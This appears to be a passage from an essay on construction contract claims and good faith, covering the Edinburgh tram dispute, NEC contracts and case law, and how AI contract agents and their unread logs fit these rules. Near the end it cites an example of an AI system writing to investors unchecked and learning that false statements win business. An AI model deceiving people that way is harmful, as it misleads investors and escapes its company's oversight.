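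The construction price of £238.6 million was based on a list of pricing assumptions. If the facts differed from an assumption, the difference counted as a change under the contract, and the consortium could claim for it. Both sides knew when they signed that some assumptions were false, and they acknowledged this in the contract. Two weeks earlier, the council's chief executive had told councillors that 95% of the cost of the construction and tram contracts was fixed.

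The assumption about the design caused the most trouble. It allowed for "normal development" of the drawings as they stood on 25 November 2007, but defined this to exclude changes of principle, shape, form or outline specification. According to tie, this meant that the consortium bore the cost of finishing the drawings. The consortium thought it could charge for any change of shape or form, however predictable. An adjudicator decided that the new foundations at one retaining wall were the kind of change a builder would expect, but that the consortium could still claim for them because their shape and form had changed.

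Another clause, number 80, barred the consortium from starting work on a change until the two sides had agreed a price or tie had ordered the work to go ahead under a special procedure. Agreeing the price first was tie's idea, but it backfired, as the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Adjudications and beyond* explains. Such a clause lets a client control optional extras by dropping any that cost too much. But most of these changes were needed to finish the tramway, so if tie thought a price too high, it could either pay or let the work stop.

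The consortium building Edinburgh's tram line sent its first six notices of change within a week of signing the contract. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Contractual Disputes* counts 50 notices by July, 240 by November (26 of them from tie), and more than 700 by March 2011. tie's project director had expected between 60 and 100 over the whole project.

Crews started on Leith Walk in the autumn of 2008 and kept hitting pipes and cables that another contractor should have moved. They had expected stretches of 300 metres or more and got 20 or 25 metres at a time, sometimes on opposite sides of the road. Each obstruction counted as a new change. Bilfinger's managing director said he had agreed with tie's chairman to start in good faith and settle the money later, and that his company was £2.5 million out of pocket as a result. The chairman denied this agreement. With nothing in writing, the inquiry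 could not decide whom to believe. In October Bilfinger decided to open no new work areas until the two sides had sorted out the changes, but it did not tell tie until December.

The dispute became public in early 2009, after the council had closed Princes Street, the main shopping street, for the works. The two sides were less than £1,500 apart on the cost of keeping one lane open for buses. Bilfinger expected a repeat of the problems on Leith Walk and refused to start unless tie paid its actual costs. The refusal breached the contract, which allowed Bilfinger to stop only when it hit an obstruction, but tie gave in because the street was already closed.

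Adjudicators then heard a series of disputes and mostly agreed with the consortium about what the contract meant, but in four cases they awarded only about £2.75 million of the £4.45 million it claimed, or 62%. By December 2010 tie had also settled 198 claims for £23.8 million, 54% of the amount claimed, and the consortium had withdrawn another 139. The inquiry took the reductions as evidence of inflated claims, though it warned against simply comparing the first estimate with the final sum, since early estimates for an unfinished design are often wrong. Still, checking those 198 claims saved about £20 million of public money.

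In August 2010 an adjudicator, Lord Dervaird, confirmed that tie could order disputed work to go ahead before a price was agreed only if it paid the actual cost. The consortium relied on this decision when it stopped work at many sites, according to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Mediation and settlement*. By the end of the year the project was at a standstill. The line opened in May 2014, almost three years late, and ended well short of Newhaven. Its estimated cost was £835.7 million.

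The Independent reports that Lord Hardie held tie, the council and Scottish ministers "principally responsible". He called tie reckless for signing without working out what the false assumptions would cost. Council officials had passed on misleading reports, and ministers had kept paying the grant after withdrawing the experts who would have checked the contract. He also faulted the consortium for the Princes Street breach and found that both sides had been adversarial. But most of the consortium's claims had some real basis, and even a contractor that never inflated a price would have had hundreds of changes to notify.

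### Partnering and the NEC contracts

By the time Edinburgh signed, builders and clients had spent two decades looking for ways to avoid such fights. In the late 1980s the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and military bases, began using a practice it called partnering. After awarding a contract, often to the lowest bidder, the Corps held a workshop with the contractor's managers. The two sides wrote a short charter of shared goals and agreed who would handle disagreements and how soon to refer them to someone more senior. The contract stayed the same, so a contractor with a thin margin had as much to gain from a claim as before.

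Michael Latham, a former Conservative MP, reviewed the British construction industry for the government and the main trade bodies, and complained in 1993 of "a culture of claims". His final report, *Constructing the Team* (1994), recommended wider use of the NEC contract and a quick way to settle disputes. Parliament made adjudication compulsory in construction contracts two years later. Rooke and Seymour (1995), in *The NEC and the culture of the industry*, examined why people in the industry might resist the new contract.

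Several NEC rules make the old tactics harder. An engineer told Rooke and colleagues that at the end of a loss-making job, "you look at bloody everything" for missed claims. By then, NEC's eight-week time bar rules out claims for most old events. NEC also normally values a change by its cost instead of the tender prices, so a contractor gains less from an inflated asphalt price. However, clients who choose NEC's bill-of-quantities option still pay tendered prices for the measured work. A dispute like the one over the bus lane need not stop the job, because the project manager can assess a price when the two sides disagree. A contractor can still bid low and claim often under NEC, provided the claims are valid and on time.

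### Heathrow Terminal 5 and alliances

The airport operator BAA went further with Terminal 5 at Heathrow, a project of about £4.3 billion. BAA concluded that it would suffer from a late or botched terminal no matter who was to blame under the contract, so it kept most of the risk. Under the Terminal 5 agreement, it paid its suppliers their actual costs plus an agreed profit, and bought one insurance policy that covered them all. If a team finished for less than its target cost, the suppliers shared the saving.

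This left suppliers little to claim for. If a supplier hit an unexpected cable, BAA paid the cost of dealing with it, and the supplier didn't have to prove whose fault it was. Because BAA paid actual costs, it needed access to the suppliers' accounts and enough skilled staff to check that the costs were reasonable. The terminal opened on schedule in March 2008. The baggage system then failed so badly that British Airways cancelled hundreds of flights, but the building work is still widely regarded as a success. The contract may not fully explain that success, since BAA was an expert client with plenty of future work to offer, and there is no equivalent Terminal 5 built under an ordinary contract to compare it with.

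Alliance contracts make the suppliers share overspending as well as savings. The uncharted cable from the earlier example shows the difference this makes. By staying silent, the contractor could add £140,000 of avoidable cost and earn a 10% fee on it, or £14,000. Now suppose that the contractor also bears 30% of any overspend. Its share of the avoidable cost is £42,000, so silence loses it £28,000 even if nobody ever finds out. For a fee rate *f*, an overspend share *s* and an avoidable cost *A*, silence gains the contractor

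(*f* − *s*)*A*,

which is a loss whenever its share of the overspend is larger than its fee rate. The client no longer needs to catch anyone.

Under the same formula, a contractor could still act opportunistically when the target is set. A contractor with a 30% share gains £300,000 if it can talk the client into a target that is £1 million too high. It may therefore pad its estimates before the alliance starts, when the client knows least about the job. The calculation also assumes that the target stays fixed. If the parties raise it each time something unexpected happens, they will be arguing about claims again.

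### Whether partnered projects do better

In *Project Partnering*, Erik Larson (1995) surveyed people about 280 construction projects and grouped the projects by how the client and contractor had dealt with each other, from openly adversarial to formally partnered. The partnered projects did better at controlling costs, meeting technical requirements and satisfying customers. But people who remember a project as a success may also remember its relationships as friendlier than they were.

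Gransberg and colleagues (1999), in *Quantitative Analysis of Partnered Project Performance*, used records rather than opinions to compare about 400 highway projects in Texas, half of them partnered. The partnered projects did better on most measures of cost and time.

Neither study assigned partnering at random. A manager may choose it for a job with a contractor she already trusts, and that job would probably have gone well anyway. Partnering may also look less effective than it is if clients save it for their hardest projects. Matching projects by size and type helps, but it can't account for trust, which highway departments don't record.

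The Edinburgh tram project offers a different comparison, because the same companies finished the job after a mediation in March 2011. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Post-Mar Hall* describes the change. Council officials moved into the consortium's office and worked seven days a week, and they cut the open technical comments from 2,782 to 85 in less than two weeks. The project team rearranged the schedule to save up 22 weeks of spare time, then used it when more buried pipes turned up. The builders finished about five weeks ahead of the new schedule. There was still friction, and in October 2012 the parties signed a memorandum to recommit themselves to working together.

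Better manners helped, but the parties had also replaced the senior managers and rewritten clause 80 so that work could continue while they settled the price. Lord Hardie thought that collaboration from the start would have solved many of the problems with design approvals, but not the faults in the contract. The settlement was also generous, and it is easier to co-operate on a job that pays well. Staff at tie thought the council was offering too much, and Bilfinger's profit and overheads came to 21.2% by the end, compared with the 11.1% it had forecast in 2008.

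### When finding a claim costs almost nothing

In all these cases somebody had to decide that a claim was worth the effort. The engineer who looked at everything did so because the job had made a loss. On a profitable job he might have let small claims go, and the client would never have known about them. An AI agent can look at everything on every job. There is no example of that in this history, so we can't use it to predict how many more claims clients would face or how they would respond.

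If every bidder expects an agent to recover another £100,000 in claims and to cost £10,000 to run, the reasoning in the California study suggests that competition would push bids down by about £90,000. The client saves that sum at the start, but then pays £100,000 more in claims and spends, say, £30,000 answering them. It ends up £40,000 worse off, and the winning contractor is no better off than before. A contractor that told its agent not to pursue those claims would have to bid £90,000 more than its rivals, and could lose the job. A client that wants contractors to show this restraint may therefore have to give them credit for it when comparing bids.

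Judging by Edinburgh, an agent could speed up some disputes but not others. By November 2008 the consortium had sent 214 notices but only 51 cost estimates, and tie had not yet taken a position on 99 of the 240 notices from both sides. An agent could have drafted the missing estimates, and another could have helped tie check them, so some work might have started sooner. But the two sides would still have disagreed about what "normal development" meant. Under clause 80 as it stood, an agent that identified more changes would also have created more grounds for stopping work.

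Cheap agents could also weaken the advantage of large contractors. Rooke and colleagues argued that only big companies could afford enough claims experts to turn an apparent loss of 25% into a profit of 3% or 4%, which kept smaller rivals out. A small builder with a good agent might now bid the same way. But the client can first use its own agent to compare the bill of quantities with the drawings before the tender goes out, and correct the mistakes that the estimator was hoping to find.

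## What good faith forbids when a party presses a claim

A client who corrects the bill of quantities before the tender removes one source of claims. The law limits what each side may do about the claims that remain. Lawyers usually discuss these limits as matters of good faith, a legal duty to deal honestly and fairly with the other party to a contract.

Legal systems disagree about how far the duty of good faith goes, and English law has no general duty of this kind. But judges in several countries have ruled on whether particular ways of pressing or resisting a claim were acceptable, and their rulings are more alike than their theories. These rulings mostly restrict how a party pursues a claim and seldom require it to give up a valid one, although a party that behaves badly enough can lose a claim it would otherwise have won.

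### Relying on a time bar without a warning

Bevan Brittan's *Guidance on the nature and scope of "mutual trust and cooperation"* (2017) describes a dispute between Costain, the contractor for a new safety barrier on the M1 motorway, and Tarmac, which supplied the concrete. In April 2015 it became clear that the concrete was defective. Tarmac offered to carry out one set of repairs, but Costain wanted another that cost about £6 million more. On 13 November Costain's solicitors asked Tarmac to agree to take the dispute to court, although the supply contract provided for adjudication followed by arbitration. Tarmac said it would take instructions, and at the end of the month it replied that the claim was out of time.

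The supply contract was an NEC3 form. According to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Costain Ltd v Tarmac Holdings Ltd*, clause 93 gave a party four weeks from becoming aware of a dispute to notify the other side, and set a further time limit for taking it to an adjudicator. A party that missed either limit could not go to adjudication or arbitration. An adjudicator decided that Costain was too late. Costain sued anyway, and Tarmac asked the court to halt the case because the parties had agreed to arbitrate, even though the time bar applied to arbitration too.

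Costain argued that Tarmac had led it to believe the time bar would not matter and so could not now go back on that, a defence called estoppel. It also argued that the promise of mutual trust and co-operation in clause 10.1 of NEC3 obliged Tarmac to point out the time bar and its effect.

Mr Justice Coulson rejected both arguments in February 2017. Costain's solicitor had understood that the contract required arbitration, which was why the firm had asked Tarmac to agree to go to court. Tarmac had never suggested that it would waive the time limit. Fenwick Elliott's *Costain Ltd v Tarmac Holdings Ltd* quotes the judge's view that Tarmac "did nothing 'wrong'".

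Coulson took his account of good faith partly from Australian cases. Under these cases, a party may look after its own legitimate commercial interests but may not improperly exploit the other side, according to HSF Kramer's *The limits of the duty of mutual trust and cooperation* (2017). He refused to read the clause as a general duty to act fairly because he thought fairness too subjective for a court to police between two businesses.

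He then described the most that clause 10.1 could have required of Tarmac (quoted in CMS's *Mutual trust and co-operation under the NEC*). Tarmac could not say or do anything that "lulled" Costain into falsely believing that the time bar did not apply or that Tarmac would not use it. If Costain was obviously making that assumption on its own, Tarmac had to correct it. But Tarmac did not have to explain a clause that Costain could read for itself.

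A client can therefore use an agent to check the dates on a contractor's notices and can reject a claim that arrived a day late, but not after telling the contractor not to worry about paperwork. Josh Levy's hospital owner, whose representative asked the contractor not to send notices, would have had difficulty under this rule. A client might too if one of its agents writes friendly emails proposing to "pick this up next month" while another counts the days until the claim expires.

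The duty to correct an obvious mistake is harder to apply. CMS notes that courts have not yet decided how much effort a party must make to find out what the other side believes. An agent that reads every project email could make many more of the counterparty's mistaken assumptions obvious.

### Exploiting an oversight

The best-known American case on taking advantage of a mistake concerns a shopping centre in Milwaukee. The retailer J.C. Penney sold it to General Electric's pension trust in 1968 and rented it back for 25 years. Under paragraph 34 of the lease, the tenant could ask the trust to finance improvements costing at least $250,000. If negotiations failed, the tenant could buy the property for roughly the original price plus 6% a year.

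Market Street Associates took over the lease in 1987 and wanted to build a store for a drugstore chain. Its general partner, William Orenstein, first tried to buy the property, but the trust asked for about $3 million, while the price under paragraph 34 was about $1 million. In July 1988 Orenstein wrote to ask the trust for $2 million of financing, without mentioning the lease. He wrote again on 16 August, asking for financing "pursuant to the lease" but not mentioning paragraph 34. The next day he received a form letter that rejected his first request because the trust did not make such small loans. Orenstein replied that he was sorry to hear it and would look elsewhere. Five weeks later he announced that he was buying the property under paragraph 34.

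The trust refused to sell, and a judge ruled in its favour without a trial. Richard Posner, a judge known for applying economics to law, wrote the Seventh Circuit's opinion on appeal, *Market Street Associates Limited Partnership v. Frey* (1991). He distinguished between superior knowledge and opportunism. A buyer who has studied the market may keep quiet about what a property is worth, because nobody would pay for such research if they had to give away the results. A party that deliberately exploits its partner's oversight about the contract has discovered nothing useful. Posner compared this to theft, which creates no wealth and makes other people spend money on locks. Parties to a contract similarly protect themselves by writing longer documents or investigating each other.

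His opinion also makes the duty stronger once the parties have signed. While they negotiate, each expects the other to hold things back. Afterwards they depend on each other and are less wary, so silence is more likely to deceive. This helps explain why the law might tolerate the British estimator, who spotted mistakes in a client's bill of quantities and priced them to his advantage before there was a contract. An agent that noticed the client misreading a payment clause halfway through the job would be closer to Orenstein's position.

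Posner left open whether Orenstein had acted in bad faith, and the court sent the case back for a trial about what Orenstein had believed. If he had believed that the trust would look up its own lease, his silence was honest, and the trust, a large and sophisticated investor, had failed to read its contract. A test based on belief is awkward to apply when only software has noticed the mistake.

The trial judge found that when Orenstein received the form letter, he realised the trust had overlooked paragraph 34 but kept writing vague letters. In the second *Market Street Associates Limited Partnership v. Frey* (1994), the appeal court upheld this finding and refused to make the trust sell. Market Street argued that mentioning the lease had been enough. The court replied that Orenstein could have named paragraph 34, or just said that he would buy the property if the trust turned him down.

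Market Street lost its bargain price because of how it had tried to get it. One honest sentence to the trust would have preserved the option. That sentence might also have prompted the trust to offer financing, as it did that December, and then the option might never have arisen.

The English and American cases differ less than they appear to, because Orenstein knew about the trust's mistake, while Tarmac had no reason to think Costain was making one. They could still lead to different results if a party had plainly never noticed a clause. HSF Kramer reads *Costain* as imposing no duty to tell the other side the effect of a term that side should already know. Posner thought a party was being opportunistic if it could correct a partner's mistake at no cost and chose not to.

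### Staying silent after creating a false impression

A party may also have caused the mistake that it later benefits from. The Supreme Court of Canada dealt with this in a case about clearing snow. The court had already decided in *Bhasin v Hrynew* (2014) that everyone who performs a contract must meet a minimum standard of honesty (Mante, 2018, *Mutual Trust and Co-operation under NEC 3&4*).

Mr Callow's company had a contract to clear snow for a group of condominiums in Ottawa for two winters, starting in 2012. The condominiums could end it for any reason with ten days' notice. After the first winter they decided to end it but did not tell him. People from the condominiums led him to believe that they were happy and would probably give him another contract. He did extra work for free over the summer to encourage them to renew. They gave him ten days' notice in September 2013, when it was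 too late to find other work for the winter.

Callow asked for more than $80,000. The trial judge awarded him everything except payment for the free work, but the Court of Appeal for Ontario reversed the decision because it thought any deception concerned a future contract, to which the duty of honesty did not yet apply. Five of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges disagreed in *C.M. Callow Inc. v. Zollinger* (2020), according to that court's own summary. They held that the condominiums had been dishonest about ending the current contract. The condominiums did not have to tell Callow they had decided to end it, but they could not let him think it was safe.

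Three other judges agreed that Callow should win but would have based his compensation on his reliance on the misleading statements. Justice Côté dissented because, in her view, the condominiums had a right to cancel and had not lied to him or knowingly misled him. The disagreement shows how hard it can be to tell a permitted silence from a misleading one. McCarthy Tétrault's *Supreme Court of Canada rules on the scope of the duty* (2020) summarises the test as whether a party deliberately fails to correct a false belief that it knows its own misleading conduct caused.

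Clients and contractors could easily fail this test by accident. A client might decide in June to replace a contractor while its agent keeps answering the contractor's questions about next year's work with cheerful stock phrases. To avoid this, the client would have to tell the agent about the decision, or at least tell it to stop discussing next year.

### Gaining from one's own breach

The next case concerns a price cut rather than a demand for money. Dragados, the main contractor for a harbour extension in Aberdeen, hired Van Oord to do the dredging under an NEC3 subcontract, but later gave parts of that work to two other companies. According to Mante (2022), in *Good faith, mutual trust and cooperation*, the subcontract set a rate of £7.48 per cubic metre. Dragados cut the rate for Van Oord's remaining work to £5.82 in June 2019 and to £3.80, about half the original rate, in September.

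Removing some work can make the rest cheaper. Suppose a subcontractor has agreed to dredge 100 cubic metres at £7 each, or £700 in total, and the main contractor removes half the work. NEC values the change at what the removed work would have cost, not at the price in the bill. If the cost rates in the contract come to £9 per cubic metre, the removed half is worth £450. That leaves £250 for the other 50 cubic metres, or £5 each.

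Van Oord complained that it had set a single blended rate assuming it would do the whole job, and that Dragados had then taken away the easy parts. An adjudicator sided with Dragados. Lord Tyre, the first judge to hear the case in the Scottish courts, held that the subcontract did not allow Dragados to remove work to give it to someone else. But he allowed the price cut because a breach of contract is a compensation event under NEC and is priced by the usual rules.

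The appeal judges reversed that decision in 2021. They held that only a lawful change could reduce the prices, since otherwise the contract would become a "charter for contract breaking". They also linked the price cut to clause 10.1, so Dragados could not ask for a reduction unless it had acted in a spirit of mutual trust and co-operation. BCLP's *Good faith, NEC clauses 10.1 and 10.2 and aspirations* explains that the judges relied on older rules of contract law, especially the rule that a party may not normally profit from its own breach.

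The judges assumed the breach for the sake of argument, as CMS's *The valuation of omissions under the NEC* points out, and did not find that Dragados had acted in bad faith. Dragados maintained that Van Oord had refused some of the work and co-operated in transferring it, and the judges left that question for a trial.

CMS also doubts the court's reasoning, which for the first time made an express right under an NEC contract depend on the duty to co-operate. The older rules that the judges cited did not come from a general duty of good faith, and the same Scottish court had denied in 2015 that any such duty existed. In *Mid Essex*, a case about a hospital catering contract, the English Court of Appeal had warned against letting a general promise to co-operate interfere with detailed terms. Mante defends the Scottish result because a stronger party could otherwise profit more by breaking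 the contract than by keeping it. He acknowledges the difficulty that many ordinary compensation events, such as late access to the site, are also breaches of contract.

An English judge might well have refused the price cut too, using the rule against profiting from a breach and not mentioning good faith. That rule matters for AI agents because software can easily find this kind of saving. A main contractor's agent tasked with reducing costs could compare every rate in the bill with the cost rates, pick out the underpriced items and recommend giving them to someone else. The agent would have to check whether the contract allowed this before it calculated the saving.

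### Withholding cost records

The Northern Ireland Housing Executive, a public landlord, hired Healthy Buildings in December 2012 to survey homes for asbestos. At a meeting the next month, it changed the scope of the surveys. Under the NEC3 contract, it should have treated the change as a compensation event and asked for a quotation, but it did neither. Healthy Buildings notified the Executive of the event in May. The Executive received the quotations later that year, rejected them, and assessed the effect of the change as zero.

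The Executive paid the amount an adjudicator decided it owed, then sued to get the money back, while Healthy Buildings asked for more. The Executive wanted to see the time sheets for the work done after the January meeting. Healthy Buildings refused, arguing that they were irrelevant because the contract priced a change by a forecast and the actual hours came later.

Irish Legal News' *Asbestos consultancy firm must provide discovery of all timesheets* reports that in 2017 Mr Justice Deeny ordered the firm to hand over its time sheets. He read the pricing clauses together with the rest of the contract, starting with its promise of mutual trust and co-operation, and called the firm's refusal to disclose the records "entirely antipathetic" to that promise. The time sheets were also the best evidence of what the change had cost.

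Under the ruling, Healthy Buildings could keep its full claim but had to let the other side test it. The parties had also never agreed a price, and an agreed price would normally have been final. While a price is still in dispute, a company would be unwise to let its agent withhold time sheets showing that the work took less time than forecast.

### Inflating a claim

The most expensive mistake in these cases was a claim the contractor did not believe. In 1999 the US Army Corps of Engineers hired Daewoo to build a 53-mile road around an island in Palau, in the western Pacific. Daewoo first bid $73 million, when the next lowest bid was $100 million and the government's estimate also started at $100 million. Daewoo raised its bid to $88.6 million after the government questioned the price.

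Rain and wet soil delayed the work. In March 2002 Daewoo submitted a claim for about $64 million, with $13.3 million for costs so far and $50.6 million for costs still to come. To get the second figure, it recalculated the length of the job as 2,008 days instead of 1,080, with 775 of the extra days still ahead. It then applied its average monthly costs from the end of 2001, about $2 million, to those remaining extra months. Daewoo held the government responsible for every day of delay without considering whether it had caused any of the delay itself.

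At trial, Daewoo's own experts did not use the calculation. The judge found that the $50.6 million was a "negotiating ploy" to make the government accept a different way of compacting the soil. The Federal Circuit upheld the finding in *Daewoo Engineering and Construction Co., Ltd. v. United States* (2009). Daewoo had to pay the government $50.6 million, plus a $10,000 penalty, and lost the rest of its claim.

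Three federal rules produced this result:

| Rule | What the government must prove | Standard of proof | What the contractor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract Disputes Act | Part of the claim has no support because of fraud or a false statement meant to deceive | More likely than not | A sum equal to the unsupported part |
| False Claims Act | The contractor knew that the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or was reckless about it | More likely than not | A penalty, then $5,000 to $10,000, plus three times the government's loss |
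| Forfeiture statute | The contractor knew that the claim was false and intended to defraud | Clear and convincing evidence | The whole claim, even if only part of it is fraudulent |

The third rule can cost a contractor money that the government owes it. The court cited an earlier case in which a contractor claimed $153,000 while knowing that the government owed it only $104,000. As a result, the contractor lost a later claim under the same contract.

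Daewoo argued that a claim could be fraudulent only if it rested on false facts, not just a bad calculation. The court disagreed because Daewoo had certified that it made the claim in good faith and that the amount reflected what it believed the government owed. But the trial judge had not treated Daewoo's legal arguments as fraudulent, even though he thought they were wrong. A contractor can lose an argument about defective specifications without committing fraud, but it takes a much greater risk if it claims an amount it does not believe it is owed.

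WLF's *Daewoo Construction & Engineering Co. v. United States* (2009) records that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. WLF, a campaign group that supported a further appeal, argued that contractors could now face huge penalties whenever part of a claim lacked full support. That overstates the rule, since the government must also show fraud or an intent to deceive. Still, a penalty larger than the profit on a contract could make honest companies cautious about claiming future costs, even though the law allows such claims.

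If a contractor's experts honestly think that breaking up an obstruction will take six to ten days, a claim for ten days is nothing like Daewoo's. A claim for 30 days, made so that the client will feel relieved to settle at ten, is much closer to it. The False Claims Act also covers recklessness, which should worry managers who use agents, because a manager who certifies an agent's figure without finding out how the agent produced it may be acting recklessly.

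These statutes protect only the US government. A private client would have to rely on the ordinary law of fraud and contract.

### How the general rule differs between countries

These cases come from legal systems with different starting positions on good faith. Mante summarises three reasons that the legal scholar Ewan McKendrick gives for England's refusal to adopt a general duty of good faith. English law already has other ways to deal with unfair conduct, people are expected to look after themselves when they make contracts, and certainty is considered important. Judges therefore use narrower rules, such as the law of deceit, for particular kinds of unfairness. They may also find a duty of good faith in some long-term contracts, where the parties depend heavily on each other.

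English courts enforce a promise of good faith written into a contract. The judge George Leggatt called good faith a "modest requirement" to act honestly and avoid conduct that reasonable and honest people would find commercially unacceptable. A party that breaches it may still owe nothing. LexisNexis' *Contractual good faith and loss-of-chance causation* (2025) reports on *Matière v ABM*, a dispute about a joint bid for work on the HS2 railway. The court found a breach of good faith, but the claimant recovered nothing because it had not proved that the breach caused its loss. Likewise, a contractor that complains about a client's misleading email would have to show that it would have met the deadline if the client had not sent it.

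American states generally read a duty of good faith into every contract. Posner placed it halfway between a duty not to commit fraud and a trustee's duty of loyalty, and he denied that it made anyone "his brother's keeper". He treated it as a way to work out what the parties would have agreed to if they had thought of the problem in advance. The duty therefore depends on the deal, so a court might expect more openness in a 25-year lease than in a single purchase.

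Canadian law sets a firmer minimum. McCarthy Tétrault's *The Supreme Court of Canada Clarifies the Duty of Honest Contractual Performance* explains that the duty of honesty applies to every contract and that the parties cannot exclude it altogether, even by giving one party an apparently unlimited right.

Section 242 of the German civil code requires people to perform their obligations in good faith, with regard to common practice. *Good Faith* (Fuchs and Jackson, 2015) calls this one of the most important principles in German civil law, one that can serve as a last resort against unreasonable results. A German court therefore has more freedom than an English one to stop a party from insisting on a valid right. This makes Germany the strongest exception to the general pattern among these countries.

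German building law adds a duty to co-operate. The standard terms for building work, the VOB/B, contain many obligations to inform, advise and help the other side. Breaking one that the law classifies as a full duty can lead to a claim for damages. Ignoring a lesser obligation, an *Obliegenheit*, only weakens the party's own position, much as a contractor under NEC4 loses money by failing to give an early warning.

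In the leading decision on this duty, dated 28 October 1999, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that when the parties to a building contract disagree about whether or how to adapt it to changed circumstances, they must in principle try to negotiate a settlement (Eventov, 2019). They do not have to reach agreement. But under this rule a contractor could find it hard to defend what Bilfinger did in Edinburgh in 2008, when it decided to open no new work areas and waited two months to tell the client. An agent working under German law should probably propose a meeting before it drafts a notice to stop work or end the contract.

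In construction, the two legal traditions are closer than they can appear. *A general duty to co-operate in construction contracts* (2011), an international review, found that contract law generally includes a duty to co-operate. In common-law countries such as England, courts can create this duty by implying terms into a contract.

### Whether "mutual trust and co-operation" means good faith

NEC's promise of mutual trust and co-operation came from Latham's 1994 report, and NEC's drafters have never defined it. Coulson followed a legal textbook, *Keating on NEC3*, in comparing the promise to good faith. An English judge had found in 1986 that building contracts generally include a duty to co-operate, and Coulson thought the promise might add little to that duty. On that view, deleting the clause hardly changes a company's position.

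*Clause 10.1*, an article on NEC's website, argues that Coulson got this wrong. It says he accepted that judges should give the words of a contract their natural meaning, but then replaced "trust" with "good faith", which has little legal meaning in England. The article warns that this would leave a binding obligation with no real effect. It proposes giving "trust" its legal sense, so that each party would act as if it held the other's contractual rights on trust and could not reduce them except as the contract allows.

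On this reading, the clause would forbid a client to trick a contractor into missing a deadline, because the trick would destroy the contractor's right to claim. But a trustee normally has to put the other person's interests first, and the article accepts that NEC does not require this, so its reading uses only part of the law of trusts. Latham also wrote of trading "fairly" and finding "win-win" solutions in his recommendation, which sounds more like good faith than like holding property for someone else.

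Mante looks for the clause's meaning in planning and employment law, where English judges have more experience with similar phrases. He takes the clause to require a frame of mind in which the parties have confidence in each other's credibility and work together actively. That would make motive relevant. Lord Tyre thought he could interpret the Aberdeen subcontract without asking why Dragados had taken the work away, but the appeal judges wanted evidence about the company's conduct.

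The choice of theory often makes no difference. The NEC article accepts that its own reading would not have changed the result in *Costain*. The choice could matter more in a situation that none of these courts had to consider, where a contractor's agent sends 80 doubtful notices in the hope that the project manager will fail to answer one. If every notice is truthful, the contractor has not lulled anyone or hidden any records, and it is using a deadline that the client agreed to. Under Mante's reading, the contractor's purpose in sending the notices would count against it. A court could also call the tactic improper exploitation, or "cynical resort to the black letter", as an Australian judge put it in one of the cases behind *Costain*. The contractor's position would be much weaker if it knew the notices had no basis.

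### Acts that a contract agent might perform

The table applies these decisions to a contract agent's work. "Depends" means that the answer varies between legal systems or that the cases leave it open.

| Act | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notify a valid claim on time, even if it annoys the client | Permitted | None of these systems generally requires a party to give up its own interests |
| Reject a late claim after saying nothing misleading | Permitted in England | *Costain*; a German court might prevent an unreasonable result |
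| Suggest that a deadline does not matter, then enforce it | Forbidden | *Costain* under NEC; the Canadian and American cases point the same way |
| Say nothing while the counterparty overlooks one of its rights | Depends | *Market Street* forbids deliberately exploiting the oversight; *Costain* requires a correction only for some obvious mistakes |
| Keep quiet about a plan to end the contract | Depends | *Callow* allows silence, but not if the party has created a false impression |
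| Remove work in breach of contract and use this to cut the price of the rest | Forbidden in Scotland under NEC3 | *Van Oord*; an English court might reach the same result by another route |
| Withhold time sheets when the cost of a change is in dispute | Forbidden in Northern Ireland under NEC3 | *Healthy Buildings*; elsewhere the contract and the court's rules on evidence matter |
| Claim the highest figure that the evidence honestly supports | Permitted | *Daewoo* allows claims for future costs made in good faith |
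| Claim a figure that the company does not believe, as a bargaining tactic | Forbidden | *Daewoo* for US government contracts; the penalty elsewhere depends on the law of fraud |
| Stop work over a disputed change without trying to negotiate | Depends | German building law generally requires an attempt to negotiate; elsewhere the contract usually decides |
| Send truthful but doubtful notices in bulk and wait for a missed deadline | Depends | None of these cases decides it; the contractor's purpose could count against it |

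## What a company is taken to know when its AI agent noticed

Several of these rules depend on what a party knew. Under NEC contracts, the duty to give an early warning and the eight-week period for claiming both start when the contractor becomes aware of something. The tenant in *Market Street* lost because its general partner knew of the landlord's oversight. In each case the law depends on a person having known, but an AI agent can find the same fact and write it in a log that no employee opens.

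Some companies may set up their agents to pass on only some of what they notice. In *Agentic AI*, the construction lawyers Hutchinson and Booton (2025) describe an agent that could watch site video, log hazards, adjust the work and report persistent problems to a safety officer. A hazard that appeared once might stay in the log. Hutchinson and Booton point out that traditional liability rules assume a human decision-maker.

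No court appears to have decided whether an AI agent's unread log entry makes a company aware of something under a construction contract. Suppose a client is due to deliver pumps on 2 March and does not. The contractor's agent logs the missing delivery that day, but nobody on the contractor's staff notices until the commercial manager reads the log on 30 March. She notifies a claim on 11 May. If the eight weeks for notifying a claim began with the log entry, they ended on 27 April and the claim is two weeks late. If they began when she read the entry, she had until 25 May.

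### Treating the agent's knowledge as the company's

A company has no mind of its own, so courts have long had to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. If a human agent learns something it is their job to pass on, the law generally treats the principal as knowing it, even if the agent never mentions it. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge. The main exception is when the agent is cheating the principal and so has a reason to keep quiet.

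A 1995 appeal from New Zealand shows why courts do this. Investment managers at Meridian, a company, secretly used money under its control to buy a large stake in a public company. New Zealand law required anyone with such a stake to disclose it as soon as they knew, or ought to have known, that they had it. Meridian's board did not know about the purchase. The judges in London held that the chief investment officer's knowledge was enough, because a rule that counted only the board's knowledge would reward directors for not supervising their staff.

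The same argument applies to an AI agent's log. If a contractor becomes aware of a fact only when a person reads about it, the contractor can delay its duties by leaving the log unread. But the usual rule concerns people, who can know things and owe duties. The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms in England and Wales, explains in *AI and the Law* (2025) that where the law requires knowledge, the relevant person must have known, and that what the AI system "knew" does not count.

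The paper describes a company whose AI system writes to investors without human checks and learns that false statements win more business. Prosecutors might be unable to prove either that the company knew about any particular statement or that it unreasonably took a risk it was aware of. In that case, nobody would be guilty. The example concerns a criminal offence, and a judge interpreting a building contract might be more willing to hold the company responsible.

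A judge who wanted to extend imputed knowledge to software could say that a company knows whatever it set up an agent to find and report. The judge would still have to decide which log entries count. An agent might flag 300 possible problems a week, including a 4% chance of a buried cable. That flag could be enough for an early warning, but it is much weaker evidence that the contractor was aware of an event that had already happened. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of what a corporation knows when it relies on AI, but courts have no settled threshold for which entries count.

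### *Quoine v B2C2* and the programmer's knowledge

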